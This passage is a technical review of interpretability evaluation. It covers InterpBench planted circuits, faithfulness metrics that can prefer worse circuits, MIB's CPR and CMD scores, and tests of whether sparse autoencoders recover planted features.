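Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are tiny and perform only one task each, so they draw conclusions about large models only when a method fails.

But EAP may have failed because SIIT makes the planted networks' gradients small, in which case it might do better on an ordinary network of any size. Lindner and colleagues likewise suggest that some methods might do poorly on compiled networks because they depend on properties that only real models have. EAP's low scores on InterpBench are therefore weaker evidence against it than they appear, while ACDC's errors there are harder to attribute to the planted networks.

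A method's success can also depend on how the circuit was trained into the model. Yin and colleagues introduce CircuitLasso, which records activations and uses regression to predict each component's activation from those of a few earlier components, without intervening on the network. On InterpBench it averaged 3.16 wrong edges, about as many as EAP-IG, and a slower nonlinear version averaged 2.84. But the strictness loss pushes components outside the circuit towards being constant, so a component that varies with the input is probably part of the circuit. In a large language model, many components vary with the input while doing something unrelated to the task, so correlations may be a much poorer guide there.

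Benchmark designers can't easily remove such differences. To know that a network learned the intended algorithm, they have to force it to, and then they don't know whether it still resembles an ordinary network. A rising InterpBench score is therefore harder to interpret than a rising score on an image recognition test, which directly measures the ability people want.

A researcher explaining an ordinary model has to consider every way the explanation might be wrong, whereas with a planted circuit the main remaining doubt is whether the network is realistic enough. Researchers can try to reduce that doubt by building better networks, which is a good reason to keep developing these tests, but leading the current test isn't enough reason to trust a method.

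*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested several interpretability techniques, including sparse autoencoders, on language models trained to show particular behaviours. The results depended strongly on how the behaviour was trained into the model, and more realistic training often made the models less interpretable. Large differences remained even among models that showed the behaviour equally strongly. The paper studies behaviours, not circuits with known edges, so it is only indirect evidence about InterpBench. But ACDC also tended to score higher on compiled networks than on SIIT networks with the same circuits. Planting each circuit in several ways would show which rankings of interpretability methods depend on how the circuit was planted.

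Circuit-finding methods can also be tested on ordinary language models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that used MIB to compare these methods by how faithful their circuits were at different sizes. Combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. A method that did well on both MIB and InterpBench would be more credible than one that did well on only one of them.

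### Public circuits

The networks, the training code and the list of edges in each circuit are public. InterpBench therefore has the same weaknesses as a public set of equations, including the risk that the answers are in language models' training data. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) gives agents 84 circuits based on InterpBench and asks them to explain what each component does. The paper argues that the variety of tasks makes it less likely that an agent has memorized well-known circuits from earlier research, such as IOI. The variety helps with those circuits, but newer models may have been trained on InterpBench's own programs.

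The circuits are also small. All 84 together have only 163 annotated components, about two each, so even three wrong edges may be a large error.

A secret test set would need newly planted circuits. Training each network usually took Gupta and colleagues 1 to 8 hours on a single graphics card, but training doesn't always work. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports an attempt to add 30 programs to InterpBench. One did not compile within the time limit, and 21 produced networks that failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, which left eight. If the programs that succeed are mainly those that are easy to plant, a secret test set would also be biased towards simple algorithms.

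## Circuit scores that prefer the worse circuit

Researchers studying an ordinary language model don't know its true mechanism, so they usually choose between candidate circuits by faithfulness. Many search methods also use a faithfulness score to decide which edges to keep. If the worse of two circuits scores higher, a more thorough search won't help. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng and colleagues measured how often this happens.

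### Comparing circuits of equal size

They started from 14 reference circuits. Ten are planted circuits from InterpBench. People worked out the other four by hand in models that weren't designed to contain them. Three of these are in GPT-2, for IOI, acronym completion, and "greater-than", in which the model must complete a range of years with an end year later than the start year. The fourth is in a small transformer that fills in argument names in Python documentation.

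The team created up to 180 variants of each reference circuit by replacing some of its edges with the same number from outside it. The a​mount replaced ranged from a single edge to 75% of the circuit. For acronyms, they swapped whole attention heads instead. Keeping the size constant matters because a larger circuit usually reproduces more of the model's behaviour.

Their main faithfulness score compares probabilities. If the intact model gives answer y the probability p(y) and the circuit gives it q(y), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

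KL = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)).

KL divergence is 0 if the probabilities are identical and has no upper limit. The score F is the negative of the average KL divergence over 100 prompts, so higher is better. The team computed F with resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation.

They checked F against a second measure, Q, on another 100 prompts. Q is the share of answers on which the circuit's top choice matches the intact model's, even when the model is wrong. For greater-than, Q is instead the share of valid years. Q always uses resampling, with three different replacement inputs per prompt. F misranks a pair of circuits if the circuit with the higher F has the lower Q.

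When both measures used resampling, F misranked 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs of edited circuits on InterpBench, depending on the task, and 4.4% to 7.8% on the four language-model tasks. When F used zero ablation instead, the rates were 8.4% to 70.2% on InterpBench and 18.6% to 53.4% on the language-model tasks. Random guessing would misrank about half of the pairs that aren't tied, so F with zero ablation did worse than chance on some tasks.

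Few researchers would propose a randomly edited circuit, so Geng and colleagues also tested circuits found by EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and edge-level SP. They ran each method 30 times per task and compared only circuits found by the same method. With resampling on the language-model tasks, F misranked 13.2% of pairs for SP, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG.

### Near-ties and large losses

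F and Q can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose the intact model assigns probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 to two possible answers. Circuit A assigns them 0.95 and 0.05, and circuit B assigns them 0.49 and 0.51.

| | First answer | Second answer | Same top answer as the model | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.55 | 0.45 | | |
| Circuit A | 0.95 | 0.05 | Yes | 0.69 |
| Circuit B | 0.49 | 0.51 | No | 0.007 |

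F ranks B above A and Q ranks A above B, so this prompt would count towards a misranking. But the model and B both give the candidate answers nearly equal probability, while A gives almost all the probability to one answer. Most people would probably say B imitates the model better on this prompt.

Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a tiny change near a decision boundary can flip an answer. They reply that what matters is whether choosing circuits by the score greatly reduces agreement in practice, so they report how much lower Q is for the circuit that F ranks higher. The table gives their misranking counts as a fraction of all pairs.

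| Circuits compared | Ablation used for F | Misranked pairs | Misranked pairs with a loss of at least 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, language-model tasks | Resampling | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| | Mean | 15.5% | 5.9% |
| | Zero | 32.1% | 21.0% |
| Edited, InterpBench | Resampling | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| | Mean | 6.0% | 2.2% |
| | Zero | 33.2% | 23.2% |
| Found by search, language-model tasks | Resampling | 18.0% | 0.7% |
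| | Mean | 27.6% | 2.6% |
| | Zero | 41.2% | 9.5% |
| Found by search, InterpBench | Resampling | 8.7% | 0.01% |
| | Mean | 12.0% | 0.2% |
| | Zero | 28.9% | 2.0% |

With resampling, most of the misrankings behind the headline figure of 13.2% to 24.4% are between circuits found by search that behave almost equally well. The median loss on the language-model tasks is 0.67 percentage points, or two answers out of 300 (100 prompts with three replacement inputs each), which could easily be chance. On InterpBench, the median is 0.11 points, or about three answers out of 2,700.

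The larger losses are harder to attribute to decision boundaries, because the intact model would have to give its top two answers nearly equal probability on many prompts. But they can still come from a difference between the two measures. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 1 on all 100 prompts. One circuit does the same on 98 of them, but gives the model's answer a probability of only 10⁻²⁰ on the other two. A second circuit matches the model's probabilities on 90 prompts and gives the model's answer a probability of 0.4 on the other ten, where a different answer is more probable. The first circuit's two errors add more to its average KL divergence than the second's ten, because they give the model's answer a far lower probability. The first circuit agrees with the model on 98% of prompts and the second on only 90%, but the second scores better on F because its average KL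 divergence is 0.09, compared with 0.92 for the first.

Geng and colleagues also tried two scores based on the gap between correct and incorrect answers, one using probabilities and the other using logits (the model's raw scores for each answer). With resampling, these misranked 5.2% and 6.1% of all pairs of edited circuits, respectively, compared with 3.7% for KL divergence, so changing the formula doesn't seem to solve the problem.

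Zhang tested the effect of decision boundaries more directly on multiple-choice science questions. A circuit with 2% of the edges in Llama 3.1 matched the model on 80.0% of the questions the model got right and 54.9% of those it got wrong. The model is often less sure of its wrong answers, so Zhang then looked only at correct answers that the model had preferred by similarly small margins. The circuit matched the model on only 46.7% of these, so near-ties can explain the whole gap in this case. But in the IOI task, a gap remained after the same adjustment.

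### The choice of ablation

Most of the large losses occur when F uses zero or mean ablation while Q uses resampling. The same circuits can therefore rank very differently under different ablations.

The most extreme example is InterpBench task 93. In tests with resampling, the planted circuit agrees with the network on 99.9% of answers, while the 30 circuits with three quarters of their planted edges replaced average 10.8%. Yet with zero ablation, all 30 had a better faithfulness score than the planted circuit. The same happened on task 111. Faithfulness with resampling does detect serious damage to a planted circuit. When at least half of the edges had been swapped, no worse-behaving circuit scored better than the planted one on any of the ten tasks.

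Zero ablation may do so badly here because some InterpBench networks depend on constant contributions from outside the planted circuit, which zero ablation removes. This would not explain the result for greater-than in GPT-2, where scoring with zero ablation misranked 53.4% of pairs of edited circuits, compared with 4.4% for resampling.

Zero ablation is sometimes a better choice than mean ablation. When Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with edited versions of it, F misranked 3.9% of pairs with zero ablation and 33.9% with mean ablation.

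The choice of ablation can also reverse a comparison between published methods. Zhang measured normalized faithfulness, where 1 is ideal, for several IOI circuits. The circuit found by hand scored 0.96 with mean ablation and 0.64 with resampling. A circuit from Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep, scored 1.49 and 1.00 respectively. The hand-found circuit is therefore better under mean ablation, but the Edge Pruning circuit is better under resampling.

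### How ablation changes a circuit's inputs

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. Components inside a circuit normally receive signals from components outside it. Ablation replaces those signals, so the remaining components receive inputs they would not get in the intact model.

Suppose a component in the circuit outputs max(0, u + v), where u comes from inside the circuit and v from outside. If u = −1 and v = 2, the output is 1. If ablation changes v to 0, the output drops to 0, so the component contributes nothing, even though it may matter a lot in the intact model. Another circuit could score higher by instead including a less important component that doesn't depend on v.

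In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) give an example from GPT-2. One group of attention heads copies the correct name in the IOI task, and a backup group takes over if the first one fails. When the team ablated each group separately, the effect was 0.14 for the main group and 0.74 for the backups, which makes the backups look more important. The ranking reversed when they averaged over tests that held some later components at their normal values so that those components could not compensate. The effects were then 1.16 for the main group and 0.60 for the backups.

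Geng and colleagues tested their explanation by undoing part of the ablation. They chose 100 misranked pairs from the circuits found by search. Each pair had a loss of at least half a percentage point and was misranked the same way on both sets of prompts. Fifty pairs came from resampling, 25 from mean ablation and 25 from zero ablation.

For each pair, they grouped the ablated connections by the component that receives them. They then picked some groups at random and restored the signals those connections carry in the intact model. They tried up to ten selections at each of five levels, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. If a selection corrected the ranking on the first set of prompts, they tested it on the second.

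This reversed the misranking in 96 of the 100 cases. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups, typically a single group with 17 connections, was enough. A small part of the surrounding network can therefore determine which circuit looks more faithful.

However, the experiment doesn't show that context distortion caused the original mistakes. The search had up to 50 attempts per pair, and many pairs were already close. If each attempt had an independent one-in-four chance of reversing a ranking, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 94% of the time. The team ran no matched random controls. A useful control would be to run the same search on correctly ranked pairs and count how often it reverses them. If it did so nearly as often as it corrected the mistaken rankings, the experiment would show only that close rankings are easy to reverse.

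The 50 resampling cases also pose a problem, because Q is itself measured on circuits ablated with resampling. F and Q therefore come from the same kind of altered context. The two measures may react differently to it, but distortion alone can't explain why they disagree. Geng and colleagues point out another limitation, that restored signals may give a circuit information it could not have computed itself.

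### High agreement without the planted edges

Geng and colleagues state that a circuit can match the model's outputs without being the actual mechanism. Q measures behaviour, so a misranking means that F gave the higher score to a circuit that behaves worse, though that circuit may not have fewer of the right edges. Geng and colleagues could have counted the planted edges in each InterpBench circuit found by search, but they don't report these overlap scores.

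For the edited circuits, the number of edges replaced determines the overlap. On eight of the nine InterpBench tasks where 75% of the edges could be replaced, average agreement fell to between 3% and 11%. On the ninth, task 111, it was still 90%, compared with 97% for the planted circuit. This may be because the network gives the same answer most of the time. Someone who saw only the 90% score could not tell that most of the circuit was wrong.

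Q also barely reflects rare behaviour. In Zhang's IOI test set, GPT-2 made 225 errors on 26,000 prompts, or less than 1%. A circuit could reproduce none of these errors and still agree with the model on 99% of prompts. With mean ablation, an EAP-IG circuit reproduced about 99% of the model's correct answers but only 41.7% of its errors.

On InterpBench, EAP-IG circuits agreed with the network on an average of at least 99.7% of answers in each of the ten tasks, so agreement can hardly go any higher. They scored higher than the planted circuit on nine tasks and equalled it on the other. On task 2, the planted circuit agreed with the network on 97.8% of answers, while the 30 EAP-IG circuits averaged 100%. None of those 30 can be the planted circuit, because including it would have lowered the average.

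By this measure, InterpBench is saturated for EAP-IG, although the method has not recovered the circuits. In tests that count edges, Yin and colleagues found that EAP-IG still missed an average of 1.65 planted edges per circuit. Similarly, on some equation benchmarks, programs fit nearly every dataset but seldom find the formula. But a circuit that agrees with the network more often than the answer key does may include a real part of the mechanism that the key leaves out, and counting edges would treat that as an error.

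Large circuits make high agreement easier to reach. InterpBench's keys list whole components, but Geng and colleagues wanted to choose individual edges. To make the planted circuits behave as they did originally, they had to keep every outgoing connection of each planted component. For one task, this increased the circuit from 30 edges to 587, and the search methods could then return 587 edges as well. A method that returns that many edges can include many irrelevant ones and still capture everything that affects the answer.

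Saturation also makes misranking look rarer. F can't misrank two circuits that have the same Q, and such ties made up 38% of the pairs found by search on InterpBench and 15% on the language-model tasks. Without ties, the misranking rate with resampling would rise from 9% to about 14% on InterpBench and from 18% to about 21% on the language-model tasks. So part of the difference between planted and ordinary circuits comes from the benchmark's ceiling.

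The measure still identifies some failures. Plain EAP averaged only 26% on one task and 59% on another. On the other eight tasks, all four methods averaged above 93%, which makes good methods hard to tell apart.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports behaviour and overlap with known components separately because a circuit can score well on one and poorly on the other. For planted circuits, reporting both takes almost no extra work, since the correct components are already known.

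### How MIB scores circuits

MIB, the 2025 benchmark that defines faithfulness as the share of the model's preference a circuit restores, tests methods mainly on ordinary language models. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

A method submits circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges, or a ranking from which MIB can build them. Let f(k) be the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a proportion k of the edges. MIB approximates two areas:

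CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk.

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that favour the right answer more strongly, and has no upper limit. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is 0 when circuits of every size match the model's preference exactly. Circuits with a faithfulness of 3 at every size would have a CPR of 3, which is very good, and a CMD of 2, which is very bad. Researchers use "circuit" to mean either the part of a model that performs a task well or the smallest part that reproduces the model's behaviour, including its failures. Mueller and colleagues offer both metrics for this reason, but only CMD suits the second meaning.

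Vaidyanathan and colleagues object that both areas give a circuit's performance at 50–51% of the network as much weight as its performance at 1–2%. Almost any ranking of components recovers the behaviour once half of the network is included, so the comparison between small circuits, which people might be able to understand, has little effect on the score.

Faithfulness has no clear upper or lower bound, so Mueller and colleagues also included one InterpBench network, on which they could compute AUROC against the planted edges. The table compares AUROC with CMD for the IOI task, using results on private test data from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. The two EAP-IG versions differ in whether they vary the model's inputs or its internal activations when averaging gradients. Optimal ablation replaces signals with learned constants.

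| Method | AUROC, planted circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 (lower is better) | CMD, Qwen 2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, optimal ablation | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| EAP, resampling | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Both measures easily separate the real methods from random scores, and the activation version of EAP-IG does best on both, but the rankings otherwise have little in common. The input version of EAP-IG is nearly the best at imitating Qwen but the worst of the five at finding planted edges. EAP with mean ablation is second at finding planted edges and last at imitating Qwen. The rank correlation between AUROC and CMD on Qwen is exactly zero for these five methods.

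This is weak evidence that faithfulness and recovery diverge, since it comes from five related methods and one planted network. MIB also computes faithfulness with resampling, which probably favors methods that search with resampling. But this comparison doesn't support the idea that a good CMD score on a language model indicates a method that finds true edges. The new methods submitted to the 2025 competition could have provided more evidence, but the results include no AUROC for them.

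CPR and CMD also favor different circuits. In the same results, the input version of EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 for IOI in Gemma 2. The CPR of any one set of circuits can't exceed 1 + CMD, which here is 1.04, so the two scores must come from different sets, presumably one built to strengthen the correct answer and the other to imitate the model. Of the two approaches that stood out in the competition, combining methods gave the strongest CPR scores, while filtering out unstable edges did especially well on CMD.

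In September 2026, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reported that its edge-level method was first on MIB's official leaderboard, with an average score of 5.6. If this is a CPR, like the paper's other results on MIB, the circuits' margin for the correct answer is on average 5.6 times the full model's, measured from the fully ablated baseline. The CMD of the same circuits would then be at least 4.6, far worse than the roughly 0.7 that random circuits score. The circuits may isolate the parts of a model that help with a task very well, but they would describe the model's behavior poorly.

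Different methods lead when ranked by CMD. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reported that RelP, a gradient-based method, had the best CMD on three of five Llama 3.1 tasks and the second-best on the other two, compared with the methods in the original MIB paper. In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues reported that JuntaLearner, a method that learns which sets of components have the largest effect when ablated together, achieved better CMD than the published Matryoshka circuits on MIB's public test data.

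They also tested ablating the circuit itself and leaving the rest of the model alone. Their "kill" score measures how much of the model's preference disappears, and their "net" score subtracts the average damage to other tasks. JuntaLearner beat the Matryoshka circuits on both. These scores can expose a circuit that the model doesn't need or one made up of general-purpose components, both of which faithfulness can miss. But they too depend on ablation, and a circuit can score well on them without containing the right edges.

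## Sparse autoencoders: good reconstruction without the planted features

A circuit shows which components carry out a task, but not what variables they pass to one another. Researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for these variables, called features. Nobody knows the true features of an ordinary language model, so researchers often judge an SAE by how accurately it reconstructs the model's activations. If they plant the features, they can also check whether the SAE found them.

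### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE takes an activation x, which is a list of n numbers, and rebuilds it in two steps. The encoder turns x into a longer list z of non-negative numbers, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each entry of z by a learned direction and adds up the results (plus a constant):

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Each entry together with its direction is called a "latent". If training works as hoped, each direction is one of the model's features, and its entry gives the feature's strength.

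Training minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ).

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes active latents, and λ sets the balance between the two. Without the second term, an SAE with more latents than dimensions could rebuild an activation in countless ways. Newer types of SAE control the number of active latents differently:

- TopK keeps the k largest entries of z for each activation and sets the rest to zero.
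- BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some activations can use more latents than others.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold below which a latent stays off.
- Matryoshka SAEs must also rebuild the activation from only their first few latents, then from a larger group that includes those, and so on. This pushes common, general features into the first groups.

None of these methods directly rewards an SAE for finding the true features.

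### Planting 3,200 features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested these four types on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation as

x = Σ bᵢcᵢfᵢ.

Here fᵢ is a feature's direction, bᵢ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if not, and cᵢ is its strength, usually close to 1. About 20 features are active at a time. In one version, each feature is active in one out of 160 activations. In a more realistic version, the frequencies range from about 1 in 16 to about 1 in 300,000. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, matching the planted features.

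Explained variance is R² applied to whole activations. To measure recovery, the team took the cosine similarity between each true feature and the nearest latent direction:

recovery(fᵢ) = maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ).

This is 1 if the two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. An untrained SAE would score above 0 by chance. In 100 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the best of 3,200 random directions reaches about 0.35. The team's threshold for BatchTopK was 0.8, which is far above chance but still allows an angle of 37° between the feature and the latent.

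When the planted features were equally frequent, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200, while TopK found 99.9% of them.

With realistic frequencies, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

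TopK's success shows that the equal-frequency problem is solvable. It found nearly all of the features with the same width and the same average number of active latents as the other three SAE types, so their failures must have come from the methods themselves, not from many different sets of features fitting the activations equally well. The realistic version may not be solvable, because the rarest features may have appeared too seldom for any method to learn them.

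Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions, but they did not test this. The limit is also a disadvantage in one respect, because the true number of active features varies, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and TopK can't adapt to that as BatchTopK can.

### How wrong directions can reconstruct well

Programs such as Operon sometimes produced formulas that fit the data well but were not the equations that generated it. For SAEs, it is easy to calculate the gap between how well they reconstruct activations and how well they recover the planted features.

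Suppose an SAE's 3,200 directions are random, and for each activation it uses the 20 that point most nearly the same way. Their cosine similarity with the activation averages about 0.28. If we add them up, the sum extends 20 × 0.28 = 5.6 along the activation. The sideways parts point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, leaving a length of about √20 × 0.96 = 4.3. Scaled to the right length, the sum therefore captures

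5.6² / (5.6² + 4.3²) ≈ 63%

of the activation's squared length. An explained variance of 67% is hardly better than that, so it is little evidence that an SAE has learned anything about the features.

The result in the realistic version has another explanation. A feature's share of the variance is roughly proportional to its frequency, and the most frequent 8% of features produce about 54% of the variance, so an SAE that finds only those features can account for most of the 71%.

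### Random baselines on language models

Researchers can't count recovered features in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual scores can at least distinguish a trained SAE from a partly random one. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, along with three baselines:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
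- The frozen encoder keeps its random encoder weights, which largely fix the texts that activate each latent.
- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

To score interpretability, one language model described a latent from texts that activate it, and another used the description to predict which of 100 other texts would activate it. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.87 and the fully trained SAE 0.90. The table gives the other scores for BatchTopK with 160 active latents. Probing measures how well a single latent identifies a concept such as sentiment. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

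| Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The paper's abstract says that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but on each metric it compares the SAEs with whichever baseline scored best: the frozen decoder for probing, and the soft-frozen decoder for interpretability and editing.

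The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than it sounds, and it can learn a great deal about the features. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to reach a given feature exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but a latent can be useful without an exact match. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, with a cosine similarity typically only 0.02 from zero. Turning it towards the feature by the permitted 37° raises the similarity to about 0.6.

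A stricter limit on how far latents can move from their starting directions supports the paper better. When each latent must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with its starting direction, one that starts perpendicular to a feature can reach a similarity of only about 0.31 with that feature, yet the editing score was 0.68 and the probing score 0.64.

The editing score also gives 0.5 to an edit that does nothing, because it averages whether the targeted fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same. The trained SAE scores 0.22 above that, and the frozen decoder only 0.05. On another model, Llama 3 8B, one baseline explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on probing, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE.

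The probing results are better evidence for the paper's argument. Guessing scores 0.5, so the trained SAE beats chance by 0.22 and the version with a frozen decoder by 0.19. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of random latents, some will match a concept by luck.

Across the models and layers tested, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, so "match" is too strong. But the evidence strongly supports the paper's narrower conclusion that a good score doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found meaningful features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reaches a similar conclusion by randomizing the language model instead of the SAE. In many settings, SAEs trained on the activations of a random, untrained model got interpretability and reconstruction scores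 similar to those of SAEs trained on a trained model.

### Noise in the scores

Small differences between SAEs may also be due to chance. Across three training seeds, the trained SAE's editing score had a standard deviation of 0.05, about six times the difference between its score and the soft-frozen decoder's.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests on language models. The audit repeated each test on the same SAE with new random seeds, compared the scores with true quality on artificial data, and checked whether the scores could distinguish SAEs at different stages of training. Two metrics, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, failed more than one check, and Chanin recommends no longer using them. The first tests whether removing latents disrupts one concept but not others, and the second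 tests whether removing latents can stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue. The remaining metrics were noisier than researchers had assumed. Most of the audit used a single language model, so other models might give different results.

### A larger test with related features

Artificial data avoid much of this noise, but Korznikov and colleagues made every feature independent of the others. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) plants 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with more realistic relations between them. Some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 of the 16,384 belong to family trees. In these trees, a child such as "dog" can be active only if its parent, "animal", is active, and siblings are never active together. About 34 features are active at a time.

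Hierarchical features are a problem because the wrong latents can give a lower training loss. Suppose "animal" and "dog" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are active with strength 1. The sparsity penalty is λ times the total strength of the active latents, so two correct latents add 2λ to the loss. A single latent pointing halfway between them can produce the same activation with strength √2, which adds only 1.41λ. The SAE still needs a latent for "animal" alone, but not one for "dog" alone, because "dog" is never active without "animal". Its best solution therefore has no "dog" latent, even though its reconstruction is perfect.

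The mixed latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both features, so scoring each feature by its nearest latent could credit the same latent twice. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead pair each latent with a different feature, choose the pairs with the highest total similarity, and report their average similarity. They also use F1 to measure how well each latent detects its best-matching feature. F1 combines the share of the latent's detections that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences it detects.

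They tested five types of SAE, each with 4,096 latents and trained on 200 million activations. Matryoshka SAEs had the best recovery and the best F1, about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The activations therefore contain enough information to detect common features more reliably than the SAEs did, although the classifiers had the advantage of labels.

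Matching Pursuit SAEs, by contrast, had the best reconstruction but recovered the planted features poorly. They choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what the earlier choices left unexplained. To find out why recovery was poor, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256. With fewer dimensions, features overlap more, so an active feature looks more like a weak signal from many others. Explained variance rose for Matching Pursuit as its recovery got worse, but fell for the other SAEs.

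Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that Matching Pursuit fits this interference instead of the features. The random-direction calculation suggests that this is easier in a small space, where a method that keeps choosing new directions to fit the remainder can reconstruct the input without using the features' directions. The best of 4,096 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with a given target in 1,536 dimensions, but 0.23 in 256.

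### Whether the rankings carry over

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that results on their benchmark transfer to language models because the benchmark reproduces five patterns already seen in language models. In those models, Matryoshka SAEs do well on SAEBench despite poor reconstruction, and Matching Pursuit does badly despite good reconstruction. BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well. SAE latents are worse detectors than supervised classifiers, and allowing more active latents makes them miss fewer cases but raise more false alarms.

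This is decent evidence, but all five patterns were known in advance. A correct prediction about a new type of SAE would be more convincing. The comparison also relies partly on SAEBench, whose scores are noisy.

Other results are mixed. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods on how well five latents could identify a concept. Matching Pursuit came last on both language models, as SynthSAEBench would suggest, but first on both image models. Matryoshka wasn't first on any of the four models.

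Even on SynthSAEBench itself, the ranking depends on the details. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types of SAE on it, with these results:

| SAE type | Explained variance, 20 active latents | Recovery, 20 active latents | Explained variance, 100 active latents | Recovery, 100 active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
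| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Here Matryoshka SAEs rank last on recovery instead of first. The two papers used different training settings and measured recovery differently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also added a training term that revives inactive latents in Matryoshka SAEs, which improved the SAEs' results.

The table also shows that reconstruction gives some information about recovery. With 20 active latents, explained variance and recovery rank the four SAE types identically. An explained variance of 0.8 is a poor guide to how many features an SAE has found, but among these SAEs, the one with better reconstruction usually had better recovery.

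On Gemma, frozen versions of TopK scored about as well as the trained one. If the scores can't distinguish trained directions from random ones, they can't show whether TopK found the real features. The result therefore doesn't support Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that TopK's success on artificial data was an artifact of the simplified setup.

### When recovery succeeds

Choi and colleagues tested four numbers of planted features and four degrees of inequality between their frequencies, with 768 dimensions and an average of 60 active features. The table shows the average cosine similarity between true features and latents, paired one to one, for the TopK SAE and the original ReLU SAE. In the unequal rows, a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. Random directions would score roughly 0.14.

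| Features | Frequencies | ReLU | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | Equal | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | Equal | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | Equal | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | Equal | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 3,072 | Very unequal | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| 12,288 | Very unequal | 0.17 | 0.36 |

Both types succeed when features are few and equally frequent, and fail when they are many and unequally frequent. In between, which type does better depends on the problem. This may explain why some earlier studies reported that SAEs recover planted features and others reported that they don't.

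TopK scored near chance with 12,288 equally frequent features, which is surprising because it found 99.9% of the features when Korznikov and colleagues packed twice as many into each dimension. Training time may be part of the reason. Choi and colleagues trained each SAE for five passes over a million activations, whereas SynthSAEBench uses 200 million.

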